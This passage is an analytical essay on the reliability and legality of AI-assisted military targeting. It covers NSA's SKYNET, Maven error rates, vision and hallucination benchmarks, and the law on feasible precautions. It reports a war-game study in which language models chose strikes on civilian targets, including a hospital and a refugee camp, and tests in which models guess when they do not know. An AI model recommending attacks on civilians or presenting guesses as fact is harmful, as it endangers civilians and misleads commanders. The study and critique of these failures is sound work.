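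Taken at face value, a rate of 0.18 per cent means 99,000 false positives among 55 million phones, and 0.008 per cent means 4,400. E-International Relations' *Death by Data* gives 15,000 for the lower rate because it applies the rate to Pakistan's whole population instead of the phones the NSA searched. Precision also depends on the number of couriers, which nobody outside the agency knows. If there were 500, the model would have found 250 of them, and its precision would have been about 0.25 per cent at the higher rate and 5 per cent at the lower one. At the lower rate, half the marked phones would have belonged to couriers only if there were about 8,800 couriers in Pakistan.

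The analysts also ran a much more selective test, looking at only the 500 highest-scoring phones. The NSA was already monitoring 21 of these, whereas a random 500 would have included fewer than one. The analysts concluded that they were "on the right track". The result is evidence that the model could find people who already interested the agency, but it is weaker evidence that it could find couriers. According to The Intercept, the visible part of the list included supposed Taliban affiliates, members of Pakistan's own intelligence service and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". The 21 matches also don't show who owned the other 479 phones.

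The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed bin Laden several times. The slide about him lists him as both an Al Jazeera employee and a member of al-Qaeda. He denies being a member. "Whenever I made an interview, I published it," he says in The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015). A reporter who meets militants may well travel and make calls much as their couriers do, so Zaidan's phone records were poor individualised evidence that he was a courier.

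Zaidan was already on a terrorism watch list, so SKYNET did not create the suspicion against him. The presentation used him to demonstrate what the program could do. If the watch list was wrong about him, the NSA was counting a false positive as a success.

### Did SKYNET kill thousands of people?

In February 2016, Christian Grothoff and J. M. Porup argued in Ars Technica that SKYNET might be killing thousands of innocent people. They based this on the false positive rates, the size of the search, and U.S. drone strikes in Pakistan. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* repeated the charge in its title.

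One reply is that the slides describe a search for leads. The other leaked presentation, in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), lists the courier model among many analyses, including searches for overnight trips and frequent changes of handset. A "human in the loop" then evaluates the travel reports and decides which to pursue. The United States also cannot have killed everyone the model marked. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* compares the 99,000 false positives with the 3,994 people killed by American drones in Pakistan since 2004, and infers that the government was not treating every match as a threat.

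Critics often quote Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, who said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". His remark does not show that a SKYNET score put anyone on a target list, because drone crews also used phone data to locate people who were already on one. *Death by Data* (Fitzgerald, 2025) describes how the intelligence analyst Daniel Hale supported such a system in Afghanistan in 2013, using equipment on the drones to find targets' phones. That practice is dangerous because somebody else may be carrying the phone, but it does not require a model to choose the target. The NSA declined to say how it used SKYNET's results.

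The charge that SKYNET killed thousands is unproven, and the arithmetic behind it gives a number of false leads, not deaths. But calling the results leads is reassuring only if the later checks are good. In the more favourable case above, the program marked 250 couriers and 4,400 other people. An independent check that confirmed 90 per cent of the couriers and wrongly confirmed 5 per cent of the others would leave 225 couriers and 220 other people. The follow-up steps in the second presentation were not independent, because analysts were to look for common contacts, shared handsets and meeting places mostly in the same kind of phone data. Zaidan would probably have looked suspicious on those checks too, because he did meet members of al-Qaeda.

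### Signature strikes

American forces were carrying out signature strikes, which target people based on their behaviour, before SKYNET became public. An official told the New York Times a joke that when the CIA sees "three guys doing jumping jacks", it suspects a terrorist training camp, according to E-International Relations. Newser reports that a former official said up to half of the strikes in Pakistan in 2009 and 2010 were signature strikes.

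The CIA's records suggest it knew little about some of the people it killed in drone strikes. NBC Los Angeles' *CIA Didn't Always Know Who Drone Strikes Killed* describes classified reports covering September 2010 to October 2011. About one in four of those killed appeared in them as an "other militant", a label for people whose affiliation the agency could not determine. A commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations adds that the reports covered 114 strikes, in which the agency acknowledged only one civilian death. That count is hard to interpret because the same reports classify unidentified people as militants.

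Judging by pattern can mistake civilians for militants, because arguing with a militant looks much like conspiring with him from the air. A strike in Yemen in August 2012 illustrates the problem. Three young men came to a village and demanded to see Salem, an imam who had just preached against al-Qaeda. He met them outside the mosque with a relative, Waleed, who was a policeman. A drone killed all five. E-International Relations describes this as probably a signature strike, and reports that American officials knew soon afterwards that Salem and Waleed were civilians.

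Signature strikes are evidence against blaming the machine for these errors. Bayes' rule applies equally to an analyst watching a video. If most groups of men exercising outdoors are not fighters, an analyst who treats exercise as a sign of membership will be wrong most of the time. The comparison is imperfect because, according to *Deadly Algorithms*, data analytics already helped to define "terrorist" behaviour for these strikes. The machine can also still contribute to the errors. A team of analysts can watch only a limited number of compounds and usually has some reason for choosing them, such as an informant's tip, which raises the base rate before the watching starts. SKYNET, by contrast, scored 55 million phones, nearly all belonging to people whom nobody had any reason to suspect.

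Neither analysts nor models can learn from a mistaken strike if nobody identifies the dead. The blog emptywheel argues that the intelligence agencies should have to account better for the unidentified men they kill, and connects this to the machine learning behind Zaidan's score.

### A stricter rule for people

The Obama administration tightened the standard for drone strikes outside declared war zones from "reasonable" to "near" certainty. Officials had to be nearly certain that they had identified the target and that no civilians would die. They also had to show that the target posed a continuing imminent threat and that capture was not feasible. In effect, this raised the threshold that people applied, regardless of the software they used.

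*Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021) estimated the rule's effect on civilian deaths in Pakistan, using strike records from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and a method called regression discontinuity. This method fits one trend line to the monthly deaths before a cutoff date and another to those after it, and treats a sudden gap between the lines at that date as the effect of the policy. Slow changes, such as better cameras, should affect the slopes more than the gap. President Obama announced the rule in May 2013, but the researchers set the cutoff at July 2011 because officials told them the rule had come in earlier.

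The rule prevented an estimated 12 civilian deaths a month. In the raw figures, the average fell from 11.9 a month before the cutoff to 1.7 after it, while the share of the dead reported as combatants rose from 69 to 95 per cent.

Deaths clearly fell, but the evidence that the rule caused the fall is weaker. The main estimate, a fall of 12.6 deaths a month, uses data from 22 months on either side of the cutoff. By the researchers' most cautious test, a gap at least this large would appear about 7 per cent of the time even if nothing had changed at the cutoff. With 48 months on either side, the estimate drops to 8.5 and that probability rises to 14 per cent. Even these results look stronger than they are, because the researchers chose the July 2011 cutoff partly by searching the casualty data for a break. They found no significant change in deaths at the cutoff when they examined individual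 strikes instead of monthly totals, and they had no suitable comparison country in which the rule stayed the same.

Raman and colleagues acknowledge that militants may also have altered their behaviour and that the most dangerous leaders were already dead. They answer that neither the number of strikes nor the number of combatants killed changed abruptly at the cutoff, which makes it less likely that a sudden shortage of targets explains the result. But the average number of strikes fell from 5.2 to 3.2 a month, which may explain some of the decline in civilian deaths.

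Even if the rule saved lives, it may not have done so by improving identification. A crew that waits until a suspect leaves his family's house will kill fewer civilians, whether or not he is the man they think he is. The study cannot separate that effect from the effect of requiring better evidence about who he was. Signature strikes may also have continued. The legal charity Reprieve cites 2015 media reports that Obama had secretly allowed them to continue in Pakistan after announcing the tighter standards.

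## How the models perform in tests

Armed forces rarely publish the error rates needed to calculate a system's precision. The best-known figures for Maven, the American targeting platform, come from *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024) by Katrina Manson of Bloomberg. She reported that Maven's software correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In bad conditions, the software was correct less than 30 per cent of the time.

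Those figures describe software that is more than two years old, and they were hard to interpret even then. If 60 per cent is the share of real tanks that the software recognised, it does not show how often the software labelled a barn as a tank. A commander needs both numbers to work out precision.

### Maven from Somalia to Ukraine

*Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's later book *Project Maven*, reports that early algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses in Somalia in 2017 and trees as people in Afghanistan a year later. Another review, Kraus's *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026), adds that more than half of the early detections were wrong.

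The software improved, but its performance still depended heavily on where the military used it, an example of distribution shift. Models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30 per cent of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. Snow and Russian tanks that had lost their turrets also caused problems in Ukraine.

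*Point, click, destroy* also reports that Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed long after it reached Ukraine. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometres would produce 1,000 incorrect detections. If the area contained 50 enemy vehicles and the software found every one, fewer than 5 per cent of its detections would be correct.

Some of the evidence favours the software. Just before one drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice that a shepherd had walked into view. When the team ran the same video through Maven, it detected him in less than a second. Kraus describes a raid in which an algorithm found someone hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. These are single incidents, and people may remember them because the software did well. But they show that a tool that is less accurate than its users on average can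 still help them if it makes different mistakes.

Newer official statements are more confident and contain no figures. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces Maven's image-recognition models, says in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that Maven's successes include improving accuracy "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", but it does not describe the test or the conditions. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that performance has improved dramatically since an exercise series in 2023 and 2024. In that series, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. The comparison shows a large saving in staff but does not show how many of the targets either cell chose were correct.

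Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at the NGA, thinks the agencies adopt this technology too slowly, but in *Sensing the Threat* (2026) she gives reasons to expect its accuracy to vary. She distinguishes finding a tank from identifying it well enough to attack, which may require telling a T-72 from a T-90. Identification needs finely labelled images that developers keep up to date as the enemy modifies and camouflages its equipment. Secrecy rules often keep those images from the developers, and approval procedures freeze a model at the version that passed. A model can therefore do well in its acceptance test and get steadily worse in the field.

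### Vision in general-purpose models

Armed forces now use some of the commercial models that researchers can test openly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants.

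Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Giving a model more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text, presumably because a model that has misread a picture goes on to reason from the mistake. Kelly and colleagues built each family of questions from one that at least one of five models had got wrong, which makes the exam harder and its scores a poor estimate of everyday accuracy. The scores are better evidence that a model can answer one question correctly and still get the next one wrong.

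Overall scores can also hide specific weaknesses. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides visual perception into 21 abilities. GPT-6-Astra, an OpenAI model, came first outright in 11 of them but trailed a Chinese model, Qwen-3.8-Max, on colour perception. Before GPT-6-Astra was added to the comparison, all eight models had failed 461 of the 2,876 items in each of three runs. An army that needs a model to count vehicles should therefore test it on counting rather than rely on its average score.

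*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) examines why models fail at intuitive judgements about pictures, sorting 8,573 failed first attempts by cause. Errors of perception account for 53 per cent and errors of abstract reasoning for only 5 per cent. Most of the rest are failures to infer something that the picture implies but does not show. The two most common mistakes are missing a decisive visual cue and misidentifying an object, a person or a person's role. In the Airwars story, calling four porters fighters would be a misidentification of their role.

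On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80 per cent of the failures had exactly the same cause. When a second model is used to check the first, the two may therefore agree because they share a weakness, even if they come from different companies. Similarly, two indicators from the same phone records can repeat the same information.

### Proofs, guesses and facts about a building

Current AI models prove hard theorems, which contradicts the general claim, sometimes made by critics of targeting tools, that they only match patterns and cannot reason. Kelly and colleagues cite verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a formal version of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, in the language of the proof checker Lean. Lean checks every step, so it rejects text that merely resembles a proof.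 One could call this very elaborate pattern matching, but pattern matching in that sense does not rule out reasoning.

But the successes do not transfer to every tool. A language model's proof is no evidence about the classifier that gave Christo a seven.

These tests cover causal reasoning less than other skills. Only eight of the 544 prompts in *Humanity's First Exam* concern causes and counterfactuals, which is too few to rank models on that skill. Even a high score would not show that a model can identify causes in a real conflict, because a test question can supply causal assumptions that an army would have to check. For example, a good language model could probably work out that bombing made no difference in the invented record of bombing and rocket fire, once someone had told it what influenced what.

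The difficulty with Christo's building is similar. Unlike a theorem, which follows from its axioms, the contents of the crates do not follow from anything in the army's file. The phone records, the translated message and the satellite images fit either rockets or flour, so a perfect reasoner with the same file would conclude that it did not know which the crates held.

A language model might guess when it does not know an answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in which a model can decline to answer. The test's hallucination rate is how often a model guesses, rather than declining, when it does not give the right answer.

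A rate of 60 per cent means that, of the questions a model does not answer correctly, it answers 60 per cent wrongly and declines the rest. If such a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, it gives 12 wrong answers and declines eight times, so 12 of its 92 answers are wrong. A user who sees only those 92 has no obvious way to pick out the wrong ones. The test measures factual recall and does not cover summaries of records that a user supplies. If an officer asks a model to summarise an outdated record of a building, the summary may match the record and still be wrong about the building.

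### Language models in a simulated war

A model may recommend something unlawful even when it has the facts right. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested this with three then-current models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Each model played 30 simulations of a 14-turn air conflict, controlling all six countries in each one. Each turn, every country chose three actions from a menu of 30, which ranged from sending messages to bombing. The menu included five military targets, five dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five civilian targets, among them a hospital and a refugee camp.

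| Model | Civilian targets struck per simulation | Simulations with at least one such strike | Dual-use targets struck per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | about two-thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about one-third | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | about one-sixth | 14.77 |

Drinkall treats any strike on a civilian target as a breach of distinction. A strike on a dual-use target may be lawful, depending on how the enemy uses the target and on the expected civilian harm. The only statistically significant difference in the number of civilian strikes was between Llama and Gemini, and the models did not differ significantly in strikes on dual-use targets.

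For comparison, six countries taking three actions a turn for 14 turns make 252 choices, and if they chose at random, about 42 of those would be strikes on civilian targets. The models avoided such targets most of the time, and Gemini nearly always did. But the law does not allow even an occasional attack on a refugee camp, so doing better than chance does not excuse the strikes the models did choose.

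Drinkall also estimated how much civilian harm the models would tolerate. He gave each civilian or dual-use target a casualty value, such as five for a bridge and 210 for a hospital, by averaging the casualties from three real attacks on similar targets. The mean value per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The values are rough, as Drinkall acknowledges, and useful mainly for comparing models and stages of a conflict. Still, the rise suggests that testing a model with a single question could miss how it behaves later in a crisis.

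Drinkall set the same crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East to test for regional bias. Region did not significantly affect the number of strikes on civilian targets. Gemini struck dual-use targets about 1.8 times as often in the Middle East as in the South China Sea, and Llama struck them about 1.5 times as often in Eastern Europe. Most other regional differences were not significant. The study ran ten simulations per model in each region, so it could easily have missed a moderate bias.

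The set-up may have encouraged violence, since half the available actions were strikes. No human officers played the same scenarios, so the results do not show whether the models were worse than people. Newer models have replaced all three and might do better or worse.

A more basic limit is that the menu labelled the targets, including the hospital as a civilian one. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model will propose attacking a target labelled as civilian. In Christo's case, the army would not knowingly attack a bakery, and the danger is that its software has labelled one as a rocket store. A model could make that mistake repeatedly and still score perfectly on Drinkall's measures.

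### Technical ways to ground an output

Factual grounding is the link between an output and current, checkable information about the specific target. Developers can strengthen this link in several ways, each of which depends on something outside the method.

Retrieval gives a language model documents to work from. Software splits a collection into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its content. It converts the user's question the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers, and adds them to the model's input. The model can then answer from those passages and cite them. CSIS describes a Maven tool that lets users analyse documents they have uploaded, but does not explain how the tool selects passages.

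With retrieval, an analyst can open the cited record and see who wrote it and when. But the model may cite a passage that does not support its sentence, and only someone who reads the passage will notice. The record may also be wrong. If the army's newest document about the community centre is six years old, retrieval can cite it accurately but cannot show whether the centre has since become a clinic.

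Calibration means adjusting a model's confidence figures until they match how often it is right on cases with known answers. The adjustment can fail when the base rate changes. In the earlier example of two regions, a confidence figure calibrated in the first region would be far too high in the second, quieter region.

A well-calibrated program can also be nearly useless. If 3 per cent of a region's residents are fighters, a program that gives every resident a 3 per cent probability is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish fighters from anyone else. Even an informative probability is useful only if analysts know how to use it. Pierson writes that the American agencies have little doctrine for handling confidence scores and uncertainty, so analysts check by hand. She regards this checking as an obstacle to progress, but it seems a sensible precaution until the doctrine exists.

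With abstention, the software declines to answer when its confidence is too low. Raising the confidence threshold reduces guessing but leaves more questions unanswered. Abstention also works only when the model has some sign that it might be wrong, such as a blurred image, so it would not catch an outdated label attached to a clear image of the right building.

A causal model shows which factors influence others, usually as a diagram of arrows. Software can use the diagram and suitable data to estimate what a strike would change, and analysts can debate a particular arrow instead of an unexplained score. Analysts can see the model's assumptions, but those assumptions may still be wrong. The method is also hard to use in war because the enemy reacts and a correct diagram can soon be out of date.

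Change detection, which flagged the community centre in the Airwars story, compares new images with older ones. Pierson calls the technology mature, and it addresses outdated information more directly than the other methods do. A new fence, a playground or a row of parked ambulances should prompt someone to ask whether the old label still applies. But the software detects only changes in appearance, and a building can change its use without looking different from above. Someone also has to investigate the alert and correct the target record, or the next officer will still see the old label.

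Together, these methods could help in a case like Christo's. Change detection could flag the trucks, retrieval could show that the army's last report on the building was old, and a model that can abstain could return no answer about what the crates contained. The army would then know which information it lacked, but it would still have to send a drone at a better angle, ask an informant or wait.

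### Conditions for relying on a tool

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) offers commanders a way to decide when to rely on such systems. The title refers to Croesus, the Lydian king who attacked the Persians after an oracle told him that doing so would destroy a great empire. The attack led to the destruction of his own empire.

Under their framework, a commander should ask how well defined the tool's purpose is, whether the training data supports its conclusions, and how the operator will understand its output. A program that calculates what a sniper could see from a given point has a narrow purpose, and engineers can test it thoroughly. An all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence and sends commands to drones has no clear limits, so its users are likely to give it tasks that nobody has tested it on.

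The data condition is easier to meet for physical predictions than for social ones. Meteorologists have vast numbers of measurements and understand the physics, yet they can forecast reliably only about a week ahead. Analysts predicting uprisings have a few hundred past cases at most and no comparable laws. Some uncertainty would remain even with unlimited data, just as recording more coin tosses doesn't reveal how the next one will land. For these reasons, Probasco and colleagues would want much more scrutiny of a tool that predicts what an enemy will do than of one that predicts where a missile will fall.

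They also suggest that a tool could report that unrest followed in 90 per cent of past cases with the same indicators, instead of announcing a 90 per cent chance of an uprising. Christo's score might become "in 70 of 100 past cases with similar call records, analysts listed the man as a member". The arithmetic is the same, but this wording shows that the figure concerns other men and that the labels came from analysts' judgements. An officer may well ask how many of those judgements anyone had confirmed.

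Asking a language model to explain its answers is a weaker safeguard. Probasco and colleagues cite research in which models' explanations matched users' expectations but did not reflect how the models had produced their answers. They also cite other research in which such explanations made people more willing to accept wrong recommendations.

Probasco and colleagues make five recommendations, all about people and organisations. Commanders should set criteria for when a unit may use a tool and withdraw it when conditions change. Operators should train and qualify on the tool, and units should be certified frequently or continuously. Each unit should have an AI safety officer, and the military should document incidents and publish at least some of them. These measures would catch several of the failures described above, including a model that worked in Afghanistan and was taken to the Philippines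 untested. But they take time, and commanders want these tools largely because they are fast. The recommendations are based on experience with other military equipment, and Probasco and colleagues do not test whether units that follow them make fewer mistakes.

### Public tests and classified systems

Outsiders cannot run these tests on Maven or its Israeli counterparts. Kraus notes that Maven's budget is classified and that the project has been exempt from US freedom of information requests for years. Wood and colleagues accept that writing about such systems requires educated guesswork.

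Public benchmarks show which weaknesses a type of model can have, and an army that buys such a model should have to show that it has dealt with them. The benchmarks do not measure the error rate of a version that the military has trained on its own images, connected to its own databases and supplemented with its own checks. That version could be much more accurate than the commercial one. It could also be less accurate, because a strong model connected to a neglected database will write well but get facts wrong.

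The NGA has begun a pilot scheme to accredit image-recognition models. According to MeriTalk, its criteria cover accuracy, reliability and security. People with access to the results could answer many of the questions that outsiders cannot. Publishing an error rate for each type of terrain would let others check the claim that the models match humans, although an enemy could also use those rates to choose where to hide.

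Outcomes in the field are a poor substitute for test results. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, compares American strikes in Somalia during the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 and the two years after, and finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum count of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. Deaths per strike rose from about 0.39 to 0.52, so the larger number of strikes does not explain the whole increase in deaths.

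But Maven may have had little to do with it. Shortly before the software arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, where the earlier requirement of near certainty no longer applied. Kraus reports that the special operators who first received Maven found it useless, disconnected it, and only gradually came to use it. Still, the figures are evidence against any claim that Maven made strikes in Somalia visibly safer. To conclude more than that, researchers would need to know which strikes used the software, and the Pentagon rarely discloses this.

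## The reply that a human judges, and what the law asks of that judgement

A targeting tool can make frequent errors without causing civilian deaths if someone catches each error before anyone fires. Defenders of these tools therefore rely heavily on the person who reviews the output. Jessica Dorsey, the international lawyer who wrote the HCSS note on proportionality, observes that people often regard errors in support tools as non-critical because they expect human oversight to correct them, an expectation she thinks is unsafe. Whether she is right depends on what the reviewer does, and defenders have at least four different kinds of review in mind.

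### Four versions of the reply

The simplest version of this reply is that a person authorises every strike. That approval separates a support tool from an autonomous weapon and gives investigators someone to question afterwards. But it can prevent mistakes only if the person has the authority to refuse and enough time to consider doing so. Even then, an officer who sees only the recommendation may have no reason to refuse it. Christo's analyst was free to reject the score of seven, but nothing in the file showed what was in the crates.

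In a more demanding version of this reply, a person corroborates the output from other sources. The IDF describes its procedure this way, and the Lieber Institute's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (2024) quotes Israeli experts who place the tools at the "very preliminary stages" of creating and authorising a target. Corroboration requires information that the tool did not use. It also requires access to the tool's grounds, because a reviewer who doesn't know what went into a score cannot tell which sources are independent of it. An informant who has been inside the community centre would be an independent source, unless his handler had told him what the army suspected.

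Some defenders instead claim that people make fewer mistakes with the tool than without it. This claim can hold even if the reviewer misses many errors and doesn't understand the output. Testing this claim fairly requires similar officers to judge the same cases with and without the tool, and someone to know the right answers. Even if the tool improves accuracy, mistaken attacks can increase because officers attack more targets. If officers working by hand attack 100 targets a month and 15 are wrong, while officers with the tool attack 500 and 8 per cent are wrong, mistaken attacks rise from 15 to 40 a month. A defender can answer that the additional lawful strikes shorten the war, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

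The legal version of this reply is that a court would ask whether the commander acted reasonably, not how the software reached its answer. Commanders have never had to explain how a radar set works before relying on it. But they do need some reason to think it works, such as test results from similar conditions, and the time and authority to act on any doubts.

Evidence for one version of the reply does not establish the others. An army can truthfully report that an officer approved every strike even if no officer checked anything.

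### A thousand recommendations

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. One reviewer sees only the data that the tool used. She catches 20 of the errors, perhaps because a few files obviously combine data on two men with the same name. Assume she rejects none of the correct recommendations. Another reviewer has independent sources, such as recent drone video. He catches 80 of the errors but also rejects 45 of the 900 correct recommendations.

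| Review | Wrong recommendations approved | Correct recommendations rejected | Total approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Tool's data only | 80 | 0 | 980 | 8.2% |
| Independent sources | 20 | 45 | 875 | 2.3% |

These figures are invented, and real reviewers might do better or worse. Both reviewers in the example are humans in the loop, but one lets through four times as many errors as the other.

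Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, gives a reason to expect a difference of this kind. A reviewer who has only the tool's data could in principle retrace how the tool reached its result, but is unlikely to do so when there are many features and little time. The reviewer is then left with a "human plausibility test", which means looking at some of the data and asking whether the proposal seems right. Alternatively, the reviewer can apply a feature that the tool has not used.

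However, new information is useful to the reviewer only if it would probably look different when the recommendation is wrong. Wolf's example of an additional feature is the reported check that a person proposed by Lavender was male. This check could catch women the system had listed by mistake, but not men.

Independent review also takes longer. One person could get through the 1,000 recommendations in under six hours at 20 seconds each, but would need 500 hours, or more than 60 eight-hour shifts, at half an hour each. The army would also lose or delay 45 attacks on lawful targets.

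### How much checking is feasible?

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible" to verify that the target is lawful. Israel and the United States have not joined the treaty, but Wolf thinks this rule is probably part of customary law, which also binds states that have not joined.

The law requires an army to take feasible precautions, not every possible one. Wolf reads this as requiring a precaution when its benefit to civilians outweighs its military drawbacks, which can include delay, danger to the army's own troops and missed targets. Most rules of war do not allow this kind of weighing. For example, an army may not deliberately bomb civilians, even if sparing them would have the same drawbacks.

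In the example, choosing the better-informed reviewer prevents 60 mistaken approvals but loses 45 lawful targets. If the tool had made only ten errors in 1,000 and the reviewers performed at the same rates, the less-informed reviewer would approve eight of the errors and the better-informed reviewer two. Choosing the better-informed reviewer would then prevent six mistaken approvals and lose about 50 lawful targets. Whether the law requires the extra check can therefore depend on how often the tool is wrong, and an army that has never measured this cannot weigh the mistakes prevented against the targets lost. For this reason, Wolf treats measuring the tool's error rate as the first precaution.

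The duty also begins well before the reviewer sees anything. Wolf divides the process into stages: deciding which class of people or objects an army may lawfully attack, choosing a method for sorting them, choosing the features to sort by, doing the sorting, and finally identifying and locating the target. A mistake at any stage can kill civilians. In 1999, for example, NATO aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had mistaken it for a different building. Wolf also imagines an army that carefully establishes that a factory is a lawful target, then orders its pilots to attack from so high up that they can't distinguish it from civilian factories nearby. If the duty covered only the first step, it would not protect the people in those civilian factories.

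In Christo's case, then, the army would have to justify its choice of Facebook connections as a feature and seven as the threshold, as well as the analyst's three-minute review. This partly helps defenders, because better features and higher thresholds reduce errors without depending on a tired reviewer. But it also means that a human's approval cannot make up for a careless choice of features or threshold.

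The most contentious drawback of checking targets is the time it takes. Wolf includes slower operations and fewer targets per reviewer among the military disadvantages that an army may consider. Human Rights Watch argues that time pressure does not excuse a missed precaution if the army created that pressure by choosing a faster method. The two positions can mostly be reconciled by asking who set the deadline. The enemy sets it when its rocket crew is about to fire, whereas a headquarters sets it when it demands 200 targets a day but employs only enough analysts to check 50.

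Christo's case is awkward because the analyst had only three minutes to verify one software output, and that deadline came from another, a machine translation that nobody had checked. Under the principle that Human Rights Watch proposes, the army should probably have had a translator on duty before it let translated messages trigger an emergency.

### Doubt and certainty

Checking often leaves some doubt. Under Additional Protocol I, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Similarly, when it is doubtful whether a house, school or other object that normally serves civilian purposes is in military use, the attacker must presume that it is not. There is a good argument that this rule would protect the disused community centre.

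States disagree about how far the presumption goes. When the United Kingdom ratified the treaty, it declared that the rule about persons applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect his own troops. In 2015, the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* stated that customary law contained no such presumption. A 2023 revision instructs commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

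A classifier can reverse the presumption of civilian status in practice without anyone deciding that it should. Under the treaty, somebody should look for a good enough reason to put Christo on the list of members. But once the system has listed him, the analyst looks for a reason to take him off, and if the analyst finds none in three minutes, he stays on the list.

No treaty specifies how strong an attacker's reason for treating a target as lawful must be. A common formulation requires reasonable grounds to believe the target is lawful. Wolf shows why this standard is difficult to apply to a score. Suppose a person with all ten of a system's indicators has a 90 per cent probability of belonging to the enemy force, a person with nine has a probability of 75 or 80 per cent, and a person with eight has a probability of 70 per cent. Someone has to set the minimum number of indicators for an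 attack, and raising it lets more real fighters escape.

A soldier is a lawful target because he belongs to the enemy's armed forces. His uniform is only a sign of this, although usually a very good one, so relying on indirect signs is not itself the problem. Wolf calls such signs proxy features and contrasts them with the facts that make a person targetable, such as carrying munitions for an armed group. Changing phones often and belonging to a certain WhatsApp group are also proxies, but far weaker ones. Wolf asks what probability is sufficient but does not give a figure.

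Leaving the figure open has some merit, because an officer facing an imminent attack has less time and more to lose by waiting than one who can watch a house for a week. But a flexible standard can also loosen without anyone noticing. Human Rights Watch fears that civilian protection will gradually weaken as armies grow used to treating probabilities as legal assessments. A written threshold at least gives outsiders something to criticise. A commander who attacks everyone rated 90 per cent likely to be a lawful target would have to defend about ten mistaken attacks in every hundred, even if each decision seemed reasonable when it was made.

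### The reasonable commander

Courts assess a commander's decision by the information reasonably available at the time, not by what came out later. The classic case is that of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who laid waste to northern Norway in 1944 because he wrongly believed that Soviet forces were about to pursue him. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because the situation, as it appeared to him, was enough for him to honestly conclude that the destruction was urgently necessary. A mistaken strike is therefore not automatically unlawful, whether or not the commander used software.

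Michael Schmitt, a law professor at the US Military Academy, applies this approach to the Israeli tools in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). He finds neither tool inherently unlawful and thinks both can help an army comply with the law. Modern sensors collect more information than analysts can read, and overlooked or misrouted intelligence is a significant cause of targeting errors. A system that brings together everything known about a building reduces this risk, replaces stale information sooner and leaves the analyst more time to think. Schmitt adds that failing to use such a system could arguably breach the duty to take precautions in some circumstances.

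He acknowledges that he has no first-hand knowledge of how the IDF uses the tools, and that he relies on press reports, explanations of the systems, his own experience of targeting and conversations with experts. He also says that the benefit depends on the accuracy of the process behind the output.

Much of the argument depends on that condition. Schmitt accepts the description of Lavender as a database that returns the records held on a person. Such a tool gives an analyst more grounds to examine. If Lavender is a classifier, it gives the analyst a score, and the case for using it has to rest on measured accuracy. An army that can search its files for reasons to attack a building can usually search them for reasons not to. By Schmitt's reasoning about unused tools, failing to run that second search might also be a breach.

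Schmitt thinks that critics make too much of the report that analysts sometimes spent 20 seconds on a Lavender recommendation. He argues that this review is one step among several, and that some targets, such as a rocket launcher, take very little time to verify. Verifying a person who is not currently fighting takes much longer. His point about the 20 seconds is fair, but it relies on the other steps to examine the evidence. If each later officer assumes that an earlier one did so, four officers can sign a file without any of them checking the evidence independently.

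He is troubled by reports that some analysts accept whatever the system generates. He adds that soldiers often trust their own instincts over machines, which can also endanger civilians. Experiments are needed to measure how common each tendency is, and his essay offers only experience.

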